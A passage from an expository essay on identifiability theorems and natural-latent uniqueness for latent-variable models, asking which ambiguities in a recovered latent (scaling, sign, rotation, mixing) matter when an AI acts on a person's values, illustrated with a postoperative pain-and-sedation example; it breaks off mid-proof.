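# Recovered latent variables: what identifiability theorems and natural-latent uniqueness leave open, and which ambiguities matter for human values

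## Background: hidden variables and the problem of saying what a person values

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe. A standard example is a student's ability in mathematics. An examiner sees only right and wrong answers, and posits the ability to explain why students who get one question right tend to get the others right too. Psychologists use latents to represent personality traits, and economists use them to represent quality of life.

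Much of what people care about is latent in this sense. A parent who wants a child to be happy infers the happiness from the child's face, voice and appetite. To get a machine to act on that wish, someone has to connect the wish to the right hidden variable, and the machine will have learned its own hidden variables from data. Two kinds of theorem bear on whether that connection is possible. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a latent can be recovered from data, up to a stated class of changes. Natural-latent theorems give conditions under which two latents must carry the same information. Both leave some ambiguity in the recovered latent, and that ambiguity may or may not matter to the person who has the wish.

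### Why the same predictions allow different latents

A *generative model* is a probabilistic account of how data come about. It contains *observables*, which are variables whose values the agent can see, written $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on, and usually one or more latents, written $\Lambda$. The model assigns a probability to each value of the latent and then, for each of those values, a probability to each possible observation. For the exam: first draw a student's ability, then draw each answer, with a better chance of a right one when the ability is high. To predict what an examiner will see, one adds up over all the values the latent might have:

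$$P[X=x]=\sum_{\lambda} P[\Lambda=\lambda]\;P[X=x\mid \Lambda=\lambda].$$

Data constrain only the left-hand side. Many different sets of terms on the right add up to the same total, so two models can make all the same predictions and still differ in their hidden variables.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives about the simplest possible example. A computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a hidden number $z$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it prints "heads" if $z$ is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. The coin lands heads about 84% of the time whether $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 or both 5, although the hidden numbers are five times as large in the second case. Someone who watched the coin forever would learn only the ratio.

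Their more important example is factor analysis, an old statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Suppose two independent factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ each follow a standard bell curve, and the measurements are linear mixtures of them. If we replace the factors by $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees, and adjust the mixing weights to compensate, the new factors are still independent and follow standard bell curves, and the distribution of the measurements is unchanged. But the description of each individual changes. A person who scores 1 on both of the old factors scores about 1.41 on the first new factor and 0 on the second, so "somewhat high on both traits" becomes "high on one, average on the other". A rough count shows why the data cannot determine the mixing weights. A bell-curve distribution in $n$ dimensions is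 fixed by its means and covariances, and there are only about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances to determine $n^2$ weights.

These ambiguities also arise in yes-or-no data when the traits don't follow a bell curve, as Cui and Xu (2026) proved in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*. In their model, a person with hidden traits $z$ answers "yes" to question $j$ with a probability that rises smoothly with $\beta_j+\alpha_j^{\mathsf T}z$, where $\beta_j$ and $\alpha_j$ are numbers specific to the question, and the traits may follow almost any smooth distribution in the population. For almost every setting of those numbers, one can change them slightly in any direction and find a new trait distribution that leaves the distribution of answers exactly the same. This is true even if we fix the mean, the variance and any finite list of further moments of the trait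 distribution.

Cui and Xu also show that the range of settings that fit equally well shrinks quickly as the number of questions $p$ grows. It shrinks at least as fast as $\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$ for some constant $c>0$, which is faster than any inverse power of $p$, so this ambiguity matters little when there are many questions. But they measure it only after setting aside shifts, rescalings and rotations of the traits, and adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce those ambiguities.

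The problem also arises when the two models belong to different agents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine Alice and Bob, who have each learned a generative model of the same environment and assign the same probability to every observation. Alice's latents may still be quite unlike Bob's. The paper traces this worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularized the point that theories with the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. It also lists evidence that agents' concepts often match in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have nearly all the candidate meanings before they hear it, and separately trained neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. Convergence may well be the usual case, but it is not guaranteed for any one concept, and a person's wish may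 depend on a single concept.

### Some vocabulary for "the same"

Saying precisely how much two latents agree takes four pieces of mathematics, none of them difficult.

An *equivalence relation* is a way of counting things as the same. Everything must count as the same as itself. If $a$ counts as the same as $b$, then $b$ must count as the same as $a$. If $a$ counts as the same as $b$, and $b$ as the same as $c$, then $a$ must count as the same as $c$. For example, "born in the same year as" is an equivalence relation among people.

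An *equivalence class* is the set of all things that such a relation groups together, such as all the people born in 1980. For models, the relevant relation is "makes exactly the same predictions as". In the case of the simulated coin, all the pairs $(\mu,\sigma)$ with a ratio of 1 form one class, and no number of tosses would give evidence for one member over another.

An *invertible map* is a function that one can undo. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is invertible, but rounding a temperature to the nearest ten degrees is not, because nobody can get the original reading back.

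*Conditional entropy*, written $H(A\mid B)$, is the average number of bits still unknown about $A$ once $B$ is known:

$$H(A\mid B)=-\sum_{a,b}P[A=a,B=b]\,\log_2 P[A=a\mid B=b].$$

Suppose a patient's pain is equally likely to be at level 0, 1, 2 or 3, which makes two bits of uncertainty. Learning only whether the pain is at least 2 leaves one bit of uncertainty about the level, but learning the level leaves no uncertainty about whether it is at least 2. The measure is therefore asymmetric. $H(A\mid B)$ is zero exactly when $A$ is a function of $B$, and Wentworth and Lorell use a small value to express that $A$ is approximately a function of $B$. When both $H(A\mid B)$ and $H(B\mid A)$ are zero, an invertible map connects the two variables, so each carries all the information in the other.

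Statisticians often settle for recovering a latent variable up to an equivalence class. Hyvärinen and colleagues mention that the standard method for separating mixed signals recovers each source only up to an arbitrary scaling, which people do not usually regard as a problem. The scaling is harmless for someone who wants to listen to the separated signals, but the scaling factor can be negative, and its sign matters to someone asked to turn a quantity down.

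### The pointers problem

That worry about the sign is one instance of a broader difficulty, which Wentworth (2020) stated mathematically in *The Pointers Problem*. He simplifies a person to an agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the agent's model are latents, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, which the agent infers from light and sound. The agent's utility function takes these latents as inputs, because people care about trees and feelings and hardly at all about the light hitting their eyes.

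A person values the actual state of the latent, as distinct from their estimate of that state or the evidence for it. Wentworth opens with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly under way far away. If the pictures leave it out, the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If a few pictures of news broadcasts show mass graves, the person ranks it low. From such rankings, the AI may infer that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

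Observing people's choices instead of asking them what they value does not solve this problem. A person's choices depend on their estimates of the latents, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot separate the person's values from their mistaken beliefs. Choices also give no information about how a person values things that those choices never affect. For example, someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is alive and happy, but never find out and never have a chance to act on that hope.

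The pointers problem is then the question of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latents in this person's model, if any do. The name comes from how latents seem to the person who has them, as pointers to real things. Some point to nothing, as when a person wants the ghosts of the dead to be happy. The AI's model may also contain no variable that corresponds to the person's latent. The AI can then plan with the person's model, which may predict badly, or with its own better model, in which the person's wish may have no defined meaning. Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless in general, because a concept like "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

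Abram Demski, whose earlier posts supplied the name, later separated several problems that readers had conflated. He thought Wentworth had newly clarified one of them, the mismatch between two agents' concepts. In his example, a person wants to be rid of depression and is helped by an AI whose model has many interacting symptoms and causes but no single variable for depression. The AI's estimates should be accurate about depression as the person understands it, and the AI should not aim to convince the person that the depression is gone. The person might come to trust the AI's estimates more than their own.

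Language models can use words like "pain" correctly, so they probably already contain suitable variables for many everyday concepts. But for an AI to act on a person's wish, someone has to locate the right variable, or give the AI a training signal that picks it out, and then know how its values correspond to those of the person's own variable. The AI can still do harm if it reads the variable on the wrong scale or mixes it with a related one.

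### A patient and two records

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a patient recovering from surgery has a level of pain $P$ and a level of sedation $S$, each a whole number from 0 to 3. Scales like these are in ordinary use. The clinical study *The effects of remimazolam combined with sufentanil on respiration, circulation and sedation* graded injection pain from 0 for none to 3 for severe. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Quality statement 6*, a standard for treating patients with opioid painkillers, scores sedation from 0 for awake and alert to 3 for difficult to rouse.

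Confusing $P$ with $S$ would be dangerous on a real ward, because opioids relieve pain but can also make a patient drowsy. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care treats a sedation score of 2 as a sign that breathing is beginning to slow. It tells clinicians to withhold opioids from an over-sedated patient until the patient is awake, and to give any further pain relief in a smaller dose, whatever the pain score.

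Pain also shows why we must distinguish the state from the evidence for it. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an experience in its revised definition, and the accompanying notes say that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain. A patient who cannot speak may be at level 3 with nothing recorded on the chart.

The example assumes that difficulty away. Two separate medical records, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each reveal both variables exactly and add some irrelevant detail of their own, such as the stray seconds on a timestamp:

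$$X_1=(P,S,N_1),\qquad X_2=(P,S,N_2),$$

where the noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent of each other and of $P$ and $S$. Where a calculation needs probabilities, let the sixteen combinations of pain and sedation be equally likely. With evidence this good, whatever still goes wrong must come from the choice of variable.

The patient wants less pain. The patient's *value function*, which gives how good each state of the latents is for that person, is $v(P,S)=-P$. The wish is about $P$ itself, so an AI that only lowered the number on the chart would not help the patient. Suppose an AI has recovered a variable $R$ from many such pairs of records and must use $R$ to act on the wish.

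If $R$ is the pain level multiplied by ten, lowering $R$ lowers the pain, and $R$ differs from $P$ only in its labels. If $R$ is $3-P$, a scale of comfort, then $R$ and $P$ determine each other, so both conditional entropies are zero, but an AI that lowers $R$ makes the patient's pain worse. If $R$ is the total $P+S$, knowing $R$ still leaves about 1.34 of the original two bits of uncertainty about pain. An AI that lowered this total could cut the opioid and take the patient from pain 1 and sedation 2 to pain 2 and sedation 0, which reduces the total from 3 to 2 but increases the pain.

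The comfort scale would do no damage if the AI had the correct *translation map*, a function $T$ that turns each value of $R$ into a value of the patient's own variables. The AI would then judge a state $r$ by $v(T(r))$, which here equals $r-3$, and would push $R$ up. But the predictions are the same whether the AI's variable is pain, ten times pain or comfort, so the records alone do not show which translation is correct. For each way a recovered variable could differ from the person's own, we therefore have to ask whether the difference is only a relabeling or changes what the AI pursues.

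## Working out what an identifiability theorem leaves open

An identifiability theorem concerns a class of models and an equivalence relation on that class. The class contains every model a researcher is willing to consider, and the relation determines which of them count as the same. The relation is the first thing to check when interpreting a recovered latent, because it describes every way the recovered latent may differ from the true one.

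Suppose a model produces observations in two steps. It draws a vector of latents $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ from a distribution $p$, then computes $x=f(z)$ with a *mixing function* $f$. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of mixing functions that the researcher allows and $\mathcal P$ the set of latent distributions, and write $P_\theta$ for the distribution of observations under the model $\theta=(f,p)$. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, and Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, use essentially the same definition. The class is *identifiable up to* $\sim$ if, for any two models $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ in it,

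$$P_{\theta}=P_{\tilde\theta}\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta\sim\tilde\theta .$$

If all models count as equivalent, every class is identifiable, so "this model is identifiable" means little unless the equivalence relation is specified. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) uses *strong identifiability* for the ideal case, in which each observation corresponds to exactly one latent value. Most theorems establish a weaker form of identifiability, in which some ambiguity about the latent values remains.

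### Finding every change that leaves the data alone

Take a model $(f,p)$ that fits the data perfectly, and let $m$ be any invertible map of the latent space. Replace $z$ by $m(z)$, and let the new mixing function undo $m$ before applying $f$. The observations stay the same, because $f(m^{-1}(m(z)))=f(z)$. Every invertible map therefore produces a rival model with identical predictions, and the only remaining question is whether the rival belongs to the class. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, call $m$ an indeterminacy transformation when it does. This gives a procedure:

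1. Write down $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal P$.
2. Find the maps $m$ for which $f\circ m^{-1}$ is still in $\mathcal F$.
3. Find the maps $m$ for which the distribution of $m(z)$ is still in $\mathcal P$.
4. Keep the maps that pass both tests.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that the surviving maps make up exactly the ambiguity that remains. Their proof requires invertible mixing functions that all have the same range, and it excludes discrete observations except in very limited cases. It doesn't cover the whole-number scales for pain $P$ and sedation $S$ in the hospital example, so we treat both as continuous here.

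The procedure explains why factor analysis leaves rotations of the latents undetermined, while independent component analysis (ICA) leaves their scales undetermined. Both methods assume that the observations are linear mixtures of independent latents. Factor analysis also requires each latent to follow a standard bell curve, or *Gaussian*, with variance 1. Doubling a latent gives it a variance of 4, so step 3 rules that out, but a rotation passes. ICA allows any independent non-Gaussian latents, so doubling passes and rotation fails.

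Factor analysis removes the rescaling ambiguity only by convention, however. Fixing the factor's variance at 1 doesn't establish how many points on the patient's pain scale correspond to one unit of the factor.

### Linear mixing

The usual illustration of ICA is a party where several people talk at once and each microphone records a different mixture of their voices. The task is to recover the voices, or *sources*. In symbols, $X=AZ+\mu$, where the components of $Z$ are independent and nobody knows the matrix $A$ or the offset $\mu$. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, writes out the ambiguity that no assumption about the sources' independence could remove. For any permutation matrix $\Pi$, any diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal, and any vector $c$,

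$$AZ+\mu=(A\Pi D)\,\bigl(D^{-1}\Pi^{-1}(Z-c)\bigr)+(Ac+\mu).$$

The right-hand side is again a linear mixture of independent sources, but in a different order, on different scales and with different zero points. If pain, $P$, is one of the sources, a scale factor of $-1$ and a shift of 3 turn it into the comfort scale $3-P$, so the sign problem arises even in the most favorable case.

Comon proved in 1994 that this is the only ambiguity as long as at most one source is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the proof to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under that theorem, if two linear combinations of independent variables are independent, every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

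Suppose a second model also explains the data. If $A$ is invertible, the second model's sources are linear combinations of the true ones. They are also independent, so no non-Gaussian true source can appear in two of them. If only one true source is Gaussian, it cannot appear in two either, because the two would then be correlated. Each true source therefore appears in exactly one recovered source, so the recovered sources can differ from the true ones only by reordering, rescaling and shifting.

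With two Gaussian sources the argument collapses, and the 45-degree rotation from the factor-analysis example works at every angle. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and rotate them by an angle $\varphi$:

$$U_1=\cos\varphi\,Z_1+\sin\varphi\,Z_2,\qquad U_2=-\sin\varphi\,Z_1+\cos\varphi\,Z_2 .$$

Both new variables have mean zero. Their variances and covariance are

$$\operatorname{Var}(U_1)=\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(U_2)=\sin^2\varphi+\cos^2\varphi=1,$$

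$$\operatorname{Cov}(U_1,U_2)=-\cos\varphi\sin\varphi+\sin\varphi\cos\varphi=0 .$$

Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so $(U_1,U_2)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_1,Z_2)$ for every angle. If $Q$ is the rotation matrix, replacing the mixing matrix $A$ with $AQ^{\mathsf T}$ compensates for the rotation, and the covariance of the observations is still $AQ^{\mathsf T}QA^{\mathsf T}=AA^{\mathsf T}$. We therefore cannot recover $\varphi$ from any amount of data. At 45 degrees, the first coordinate is proportional to $Z_1+Z_2$, which for pain and sedation is the misleading total $P+S$.

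When the sources are non-Gaussian, rotating them can make the coordinates dependent. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two fair coins, each worth $+1$ or $-1$, and rotate them by 45 degrees. The covariance of $U_1$ and $U_2$ is again zero. But when the coins agree, $U_1$ is $\pm\sqrt2$ and $U_2$ is 0, and when they disagree, $U_1$ is 0 and $U_2$ is $\pm\sqrt2$. Knowing one coordinate gives information about the other, so they are not independent and step 3 excludes them.

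Extra structure can remove even the ambiguity in the sources' order and scale. Forré covers the case in which the observed variables influence one another linearly, in a causal order without loops. Each source is then the random disturbance to one observed variable, and that variable determines the source's label and units.

### Nonlinear mixing

Most real data are not linear mixtures. A camera image, for example, depends nonlinearly on the position of a lamp. Once $\mathcal F$ contains all smooth invertible functions, some further ambiguity is inevitable, because two independent latents stay independent when a function is applied to each separately. The pain scale can therefore bend as well as stretch. The statistician Georges Darmois found in 1952 why the ambiguity is much worse than this.

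His construction takes two observed variables and computes

$$y_1=\Pr[X_1\le x_1],\qquad y_2=\Pr[X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1].$$

The first number, $y_1$, is the percentile of $x_1$. The second, $y_2$, is the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. Percentiles of a continuous variable are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this holds for $y_2$ whatever the value of $x_1$, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent. Since one can also compute the observations from $y_1$ and $y_2$, they are a valid pair of independent latents.

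Suppose pain $P$ and sedation $S$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and we observe $X_1=P+S$ and $X_2=S$. For totals up to 1, the construction gives $y_1=(P+S)^2/2$ and $y_2=S/(P+S)$. A patient with pain 0.2 and sedation 0.6 and a patient with pain 0.6 and sedation 0.2 both get $y_1=0.32$, with $y_2=0.75$ for the first and $y_2=0.25$ for the second. The first "independent component" is therefore the same for both patients, though one has three times the pain of the other. If we start with $X_2$ instead, the same construction happens to return $S$ and $P$ exactly. Both answers fit the data perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer the correct one. Linear ICA would have recovered pain and sedation from these data up to order, scale and shift, so the failure comes entirely from allowing nonlinear mixing functions.

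Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the construction in 1999. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that one can replace $x_1$ with almost any function of both observations before applying the same recipe, so almost any such function can serve as an independent component. This ambiguity remains even if the source distributions are known exactly. Gresele and colleagues show that converting each source to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back gives coordinates that are mixtures of the sources but have the same distribution as the originals.

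Research since then has looked for restrictions on the mixing function, or for richer data, that rule out these impostors.

### Four classes of ambiguity

Most of the theorems show that the latent is determined up to one of a few equivalence relations. In the formulas below, $\hat z$ is the recovered latent and $\pi$ is a permutation of the coordinates.

| Class | Formula | What might appear in place of pain |
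|---|---|---|
| Permutation with scaling | $\hat z_i=a_i z_{\pi(i)}+b_i$, with $a_i\neq0$ | Sedation, ten times pain, or comfort $3-P$ |
| Permutation with elementwise reparametrization | $\hat z_i=h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$, with each $h_i$ invertible | Also $P^2$ or $e^{-P}$ |
| Affine | $\hat z=Az+b$, with $A$ invertible | $P+S$, alongside $P-S$ |
| Blocks up to an invertible map | $\hat z_{B_k}=\Psi_k(z_{B_{\pi(k)}})$, with each $\Psi_k$ invertible | Any coordinate of an invertible scrambling of $P$ and $S$ |

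The classes run roughly from tightest to loosest, but neither of the middle two contains the other, because only elementwise maps can change a coordinate's scale nonlinearly and only affine maps can mix coordinates. Mixing is usually more serious for a person's values, though that depends on the value function. A continuous invertible function of one variable is always increasing or always decreasing, so an elementwise map can stretch or reverse the pain scale but cannot otherwise reorder its levels.

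Linear ICA leaves the smallest class of equivalent solutions, but it assumes linear mixing and independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. The other theorems allow nonlinear mixing but require other assumptions.

### Elementwise recovery from an auxiliary variable

Khemakhem and colleagues obtained elementwise recovery in 2020 with the help of an *auxiliary variable* $u$, such as a class label or the time of a recording. They built the result into a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into latents and to regenerate the data from them, and called the method iVAE. The latents must be independent once $u$ is known, and their distributions must change with $u$ in a particular way:

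$$p(z_i\mid u)\;\propto\; Q_i(z_i)\exp\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{i,j}(z_i)\,\lambda_{i,j}(u)\Bigr].$$

The functions $T_{i,j}$ are fixed summaries of the latent, and only their weights $\lambda_{i,j}$ depend on $u$. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, the summaries are $z$ and $z^2$, so $k=2$.

The first theorem recovers the summaries up to an affine map, $T(z)=A\,\tilde T(\tilde z)+c$. It requires $nk+1$ values of $u$ at which the weights differ in sufficiently varied directions, which is five values for two latents and $k=2$. A second theorem shows that, when $k$ is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, the matrix $A$ can only permute the latents and act within each one, which leaves the elementwise class.

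A calculation shows why the auxiliary variable helps. Suppose pain and sedation are independent Gaussians, both with variance 1 in the first hour after surgery. In the second hour, the variance of pain rises to 4 while that of sedation stays at 1. The 45-degree rotation doesn't change the covariances in the first hour. In the second hour, the rotated coordinates have covariance $(4-1)/2=1.5$, so they are no longer independent and we can rule out the rotation. If only the means had changed, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the rotated means would also have been permissible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the mixing cannot be removed in that special case.

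Independence given $u$ is a strong assumption. Patients in more pain tend to get more opioid, which makes them drowsier, so pain and sedation would probably be dependent within any one hour. The published paper also claimed that the result covered discrete observations, but its authors later found an error in the proof for that case and withdrew the claim.

### Elementwise recovery from interventions

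Latents that influence one another need a different approach. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) assume that the latents form a causal graph without loops and that a smooth, invertible mixing function turns them into observations. The learner has several datasets from the same system, each collected under a *perfect intervention* on one latent, which replaces that latent's usual mechanism and cuts off all influence from its causes. The learner need not know which latent each intervention targeted.

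With two latents, one ordinary dataset and one perfect intervention on each latent are enough, provided that the old and new mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. For any number of latents, the theorem requires two datasets per latent, each from a different perfect intervention on it, and the learner has to know which datasets come from interventions on the same latent.

The central step of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose $V_1$ influences $V_2$, and let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the recovered latents, with $V_1=\psi_1(Z_1,Z_2)$. Compare the ordinary data with the data after an intervention that changes the density of $V_1$ from $p_1$ to $\tilde p_1$. When the recovered latent $Z_1$ has correctly taken up this intervention, everything that both datasets share cancels in the ratio of the densities, and what remains is

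$$\frac{\tilde q_1(z_1)}{q_1(z_1)}=\frac{\tilde p_1(\psi_1(z_1,z_2))}{p_1(\psi_1(z_1,z_2))},$$

where $q_1$ and $\tilde q_1$ are the corresponding densities of $Z_1$. The left-hand side does not depend on $z_2$. The theorem assumes that the ratio on the right changes whenever its argument does, so $\psi_1$ cannot depend on $z_2$ either, and $V_1$ is a function of $Z_1$ alone.

The causal graph also limits the permutations, because a reordering must preserve every arrow. In the graph $V_1\rightarrow V_3\leftarrow V_2$, one can swap $V_1$ with $V_2$ but neither with $V_3$. If pain influences sedation and there are no other latents, one cannot swap the two. If they are independent, as in the example of the two medical records, the graph has no arrows and one can still swap them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that further interventions cannot reduce this ambiguity, because each intervention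 on the true latents has an equally simple counterpart on the relabeled ones.

Perfect interventions are hard to perform. Changing an opioid dose, for example, affects both pain and sedation, so it intervenes on two latents at once. Changing only the random part of a latent while its causes still act on it is not enough either, because independent latents could then explain the data as well as the causally related ones.

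### Linear recovery and the Gaussian condition

The most active line of work in 2026 is on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to make their representations of related inputs, such as consecutive video frames, predictable from one another, without reconstructing the inputs. LeJEPA, one version, pulls the representations of related inputs together and forces the representations as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which prevents the network from mapping every input to the same point.

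Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when this recovers the latents. They assume $n$ independent standard Gaussian latents that drift slightly between one input and the next:

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. Let $h$ be the map from the true latents to the representation. Among all maps for which $h(z)$ is standard Gaussian, the average squared distance between $h(z')$ and $h(z)$ is at least $2(1-\rho)n$, and it reaches this minimum exactly when $h(z)=Qz$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or reflection. They checked the proofs in the proof language Lean, taking some standard background lemmas as given.

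The proof splits each coordinate of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which account for fractions $w_1,w_2,w_3,\dots$ of its variance. The correlation between successive values of the coordinate is

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\cdots\;\le\;\rho .$$

With $\rho=0.9$, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Any nonlinearity makes the representation less predictable, so a representation at the training optimum has none.

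An orthogonal map leaves less ambiguity than an affine one, but mostly because the theorem puts both sets of latents in standard units. If the true latents keep their original means and variances, the recovered latents are an affine function of them.

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for worlds with independent latents, an unchanging distribution, and noise added to a function of the current state. If every optimal representation with standardized covariance is linear in such a world, the latents must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest-changing feature of a latent is still a monotonic function of it, but not a linear one. Gaussian latents are therefore the only ones in this class that guarantee linear recovery, and they are also the ones for which rotations go undetected.

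This uniqueness holds only in ordinary flat space. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to latents that live on curved surfaces, such as the direction from which a camera views an object. A uniform distribution on a sphere also gives linear recovery if the training target is the same sphere. The remaining ambiguity consists of the rotations and reflections that map the surface onto itself, which for a sphere means all of them. The two joint angles of a robot arm form a doughnut-shaped surface, which has far fewer symmetries. If the angles are uniformly distributed and the surface's two circles have the same radius, the only remaining ambiguities are swapping the joints, shifting the zero of an angle and reversing its direction, so each recovered angle depends on only one joint.

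In flat space, determining the rotation requires evidence beyond the distribution of the latents. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the set of observed variables that each latent affects, which the paper calls its dependency footprint. Suppose pain affects only a patient's heart rate and facial expression, and sedation affects only breathing and eyelids, for a total of four links. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate affects all four observed variables, for a total of eight. The method searches for the rotation with the fewest links. The paper proves that this recovers the latents up to order and sign if no two latents have the same footprint and the effects on each observed variable never cancel in a fixed proportion.

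The no-cancellation condition excludes some simple cases. If the two observations are $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$, the true latents have four links to the observations, while the rotated pair $(z_1\pm z_2)/\sqrt2$ has only two, so the method would select the wrong pair. More generally, the condition fails for any purely linear mixture in which some observation depends on two latents.

### Recovery of blocks

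Some theorems guarantee that groups of latents can be separated from one another, but not that the latents within each group can be. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this weaker guarantee as often more realistic than recovering each latent individually.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, derive it from how the latents act on the observations. In their simplest theorem, each block affects its own set of observed coordinates, as when two patients in a photograph occupy different pixels. If the model's blocks are separated in the same way, the maps are smooth, and no block can be split into smaller parts that act on separate coordinates, then the model recovers each block up to an arbitrary smooth invertible map. The blocks need not be statistically independent, which removes the assumption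 that caused trouble for iVAE. Another theorem allows the affected coordinates to overlap, under extra sparsity conditions.

An AI's representation of the photograph would have an identifiable block for each of the two patients. The part of a block that represents pain would not be identifiable unless pain and sedation also showed up in different pixels, in which case the block would split.

### The assumption of a true latent

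All these theorems compare the recovered latent with one that actually generated the data through a mechanism in the assumed class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that anyone who speaks of recovering true latents therefore takes the philosophical position that the latents are real and that the model class contains the true process.

Data can sometimes provide evidence against the assumption that the sources are independent. If no linear unmixing of the observations gives independent components, the linear ICA model is wrong. But a good fit is only weak evidence for independence. As Gresele and colleagues note, Darmois's construction produces independent latents from any continuous data, even when the true sources depend on each other, so a flexible nonlinear model with independent latents will fit either way.

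Even if the assumption holds, the latent that generated the data may not be the one the person cares about. If nurses fill in the records after looking at the patient's face, the latent behind the records may be the nurses' impression of the pain. A method backed by an identifiability theorem could then recover that impression perfectly, but not the pain itself. Moran and Aragam make the related point that identifiable latents can still lack a clear meaning.

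One way around this is to do without the true latent, since the definition compares any two models in the class that make the same predictions, whether or not either is true. If the patient's own model and the AI's model both belonged to the class and made exactly the same predictions about the records, the theorem would connect the AI's latents directly to the patient's. This condition is strict, and an AI that predicts recovery from surgery much better than the patient does would not meet it.

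## Working out what natural-latent uniqueness leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell also compare two models that make the same predictions. They require each model's latent to explain every statistical connection between two observables, but they don't assume a particular kind of mixing function or latent distribution. If an agent's latent also has a second property, redundancy, it contains the same information as any other latent with both properties, in anyone's model. The theorem fixes only this information, but a person's wish may also depend on how the latent's values are ordered or spaced.

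### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob have models that make the same predictions, and they agree on how to divide the data into two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about anything else they observe. We combine all of Alice's latents into one variable, $\Lambda^A$, and all of Bob's into $\Lambda^B$.

A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once we know it:

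$$P[X_1=x_1,X_2=x_2\mid\Lambda=\lambda]=P[X_1=x_1\mid\Lambda=\lambda]\;P[X_2=x_2\mid\Lambda=\lambda].$$

Suppose the observables are two batches of rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The first batch helps us predict the second only because it gives information about the bias. The bias therefore mediates between the batches, which means they are independent given the bias. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed to a reader that this independence need hold only under the agent's own model, so nobody has to check it against frequencies in the world.

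A variable $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if we can work it out from each observable alone. That is, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that, with probability 1,

$$\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

In a photograph of a bicycle, the frame's color is roughly redundant across small patches of the frame, because any one patch shows it.

A *natural latent* is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, each containing a great many molecules. Both chunks give almost exactly the same estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because the molecules move chaotically, and once we know the temperature, knowing the details of one chunk barely helps us predict those of the other. In a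 real gas both conditions are only approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell prove their theorems with error bounds, but the exact case shows most clearly what the theorems leave open.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between the two observables, so any information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

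The proof is short when the variables are discrete. Fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator that has positive probability, and let $v$ be any value of $\Lambda'$. Since $\Lambda'$ equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$, it takes the value $v$ exactly when both functions do:

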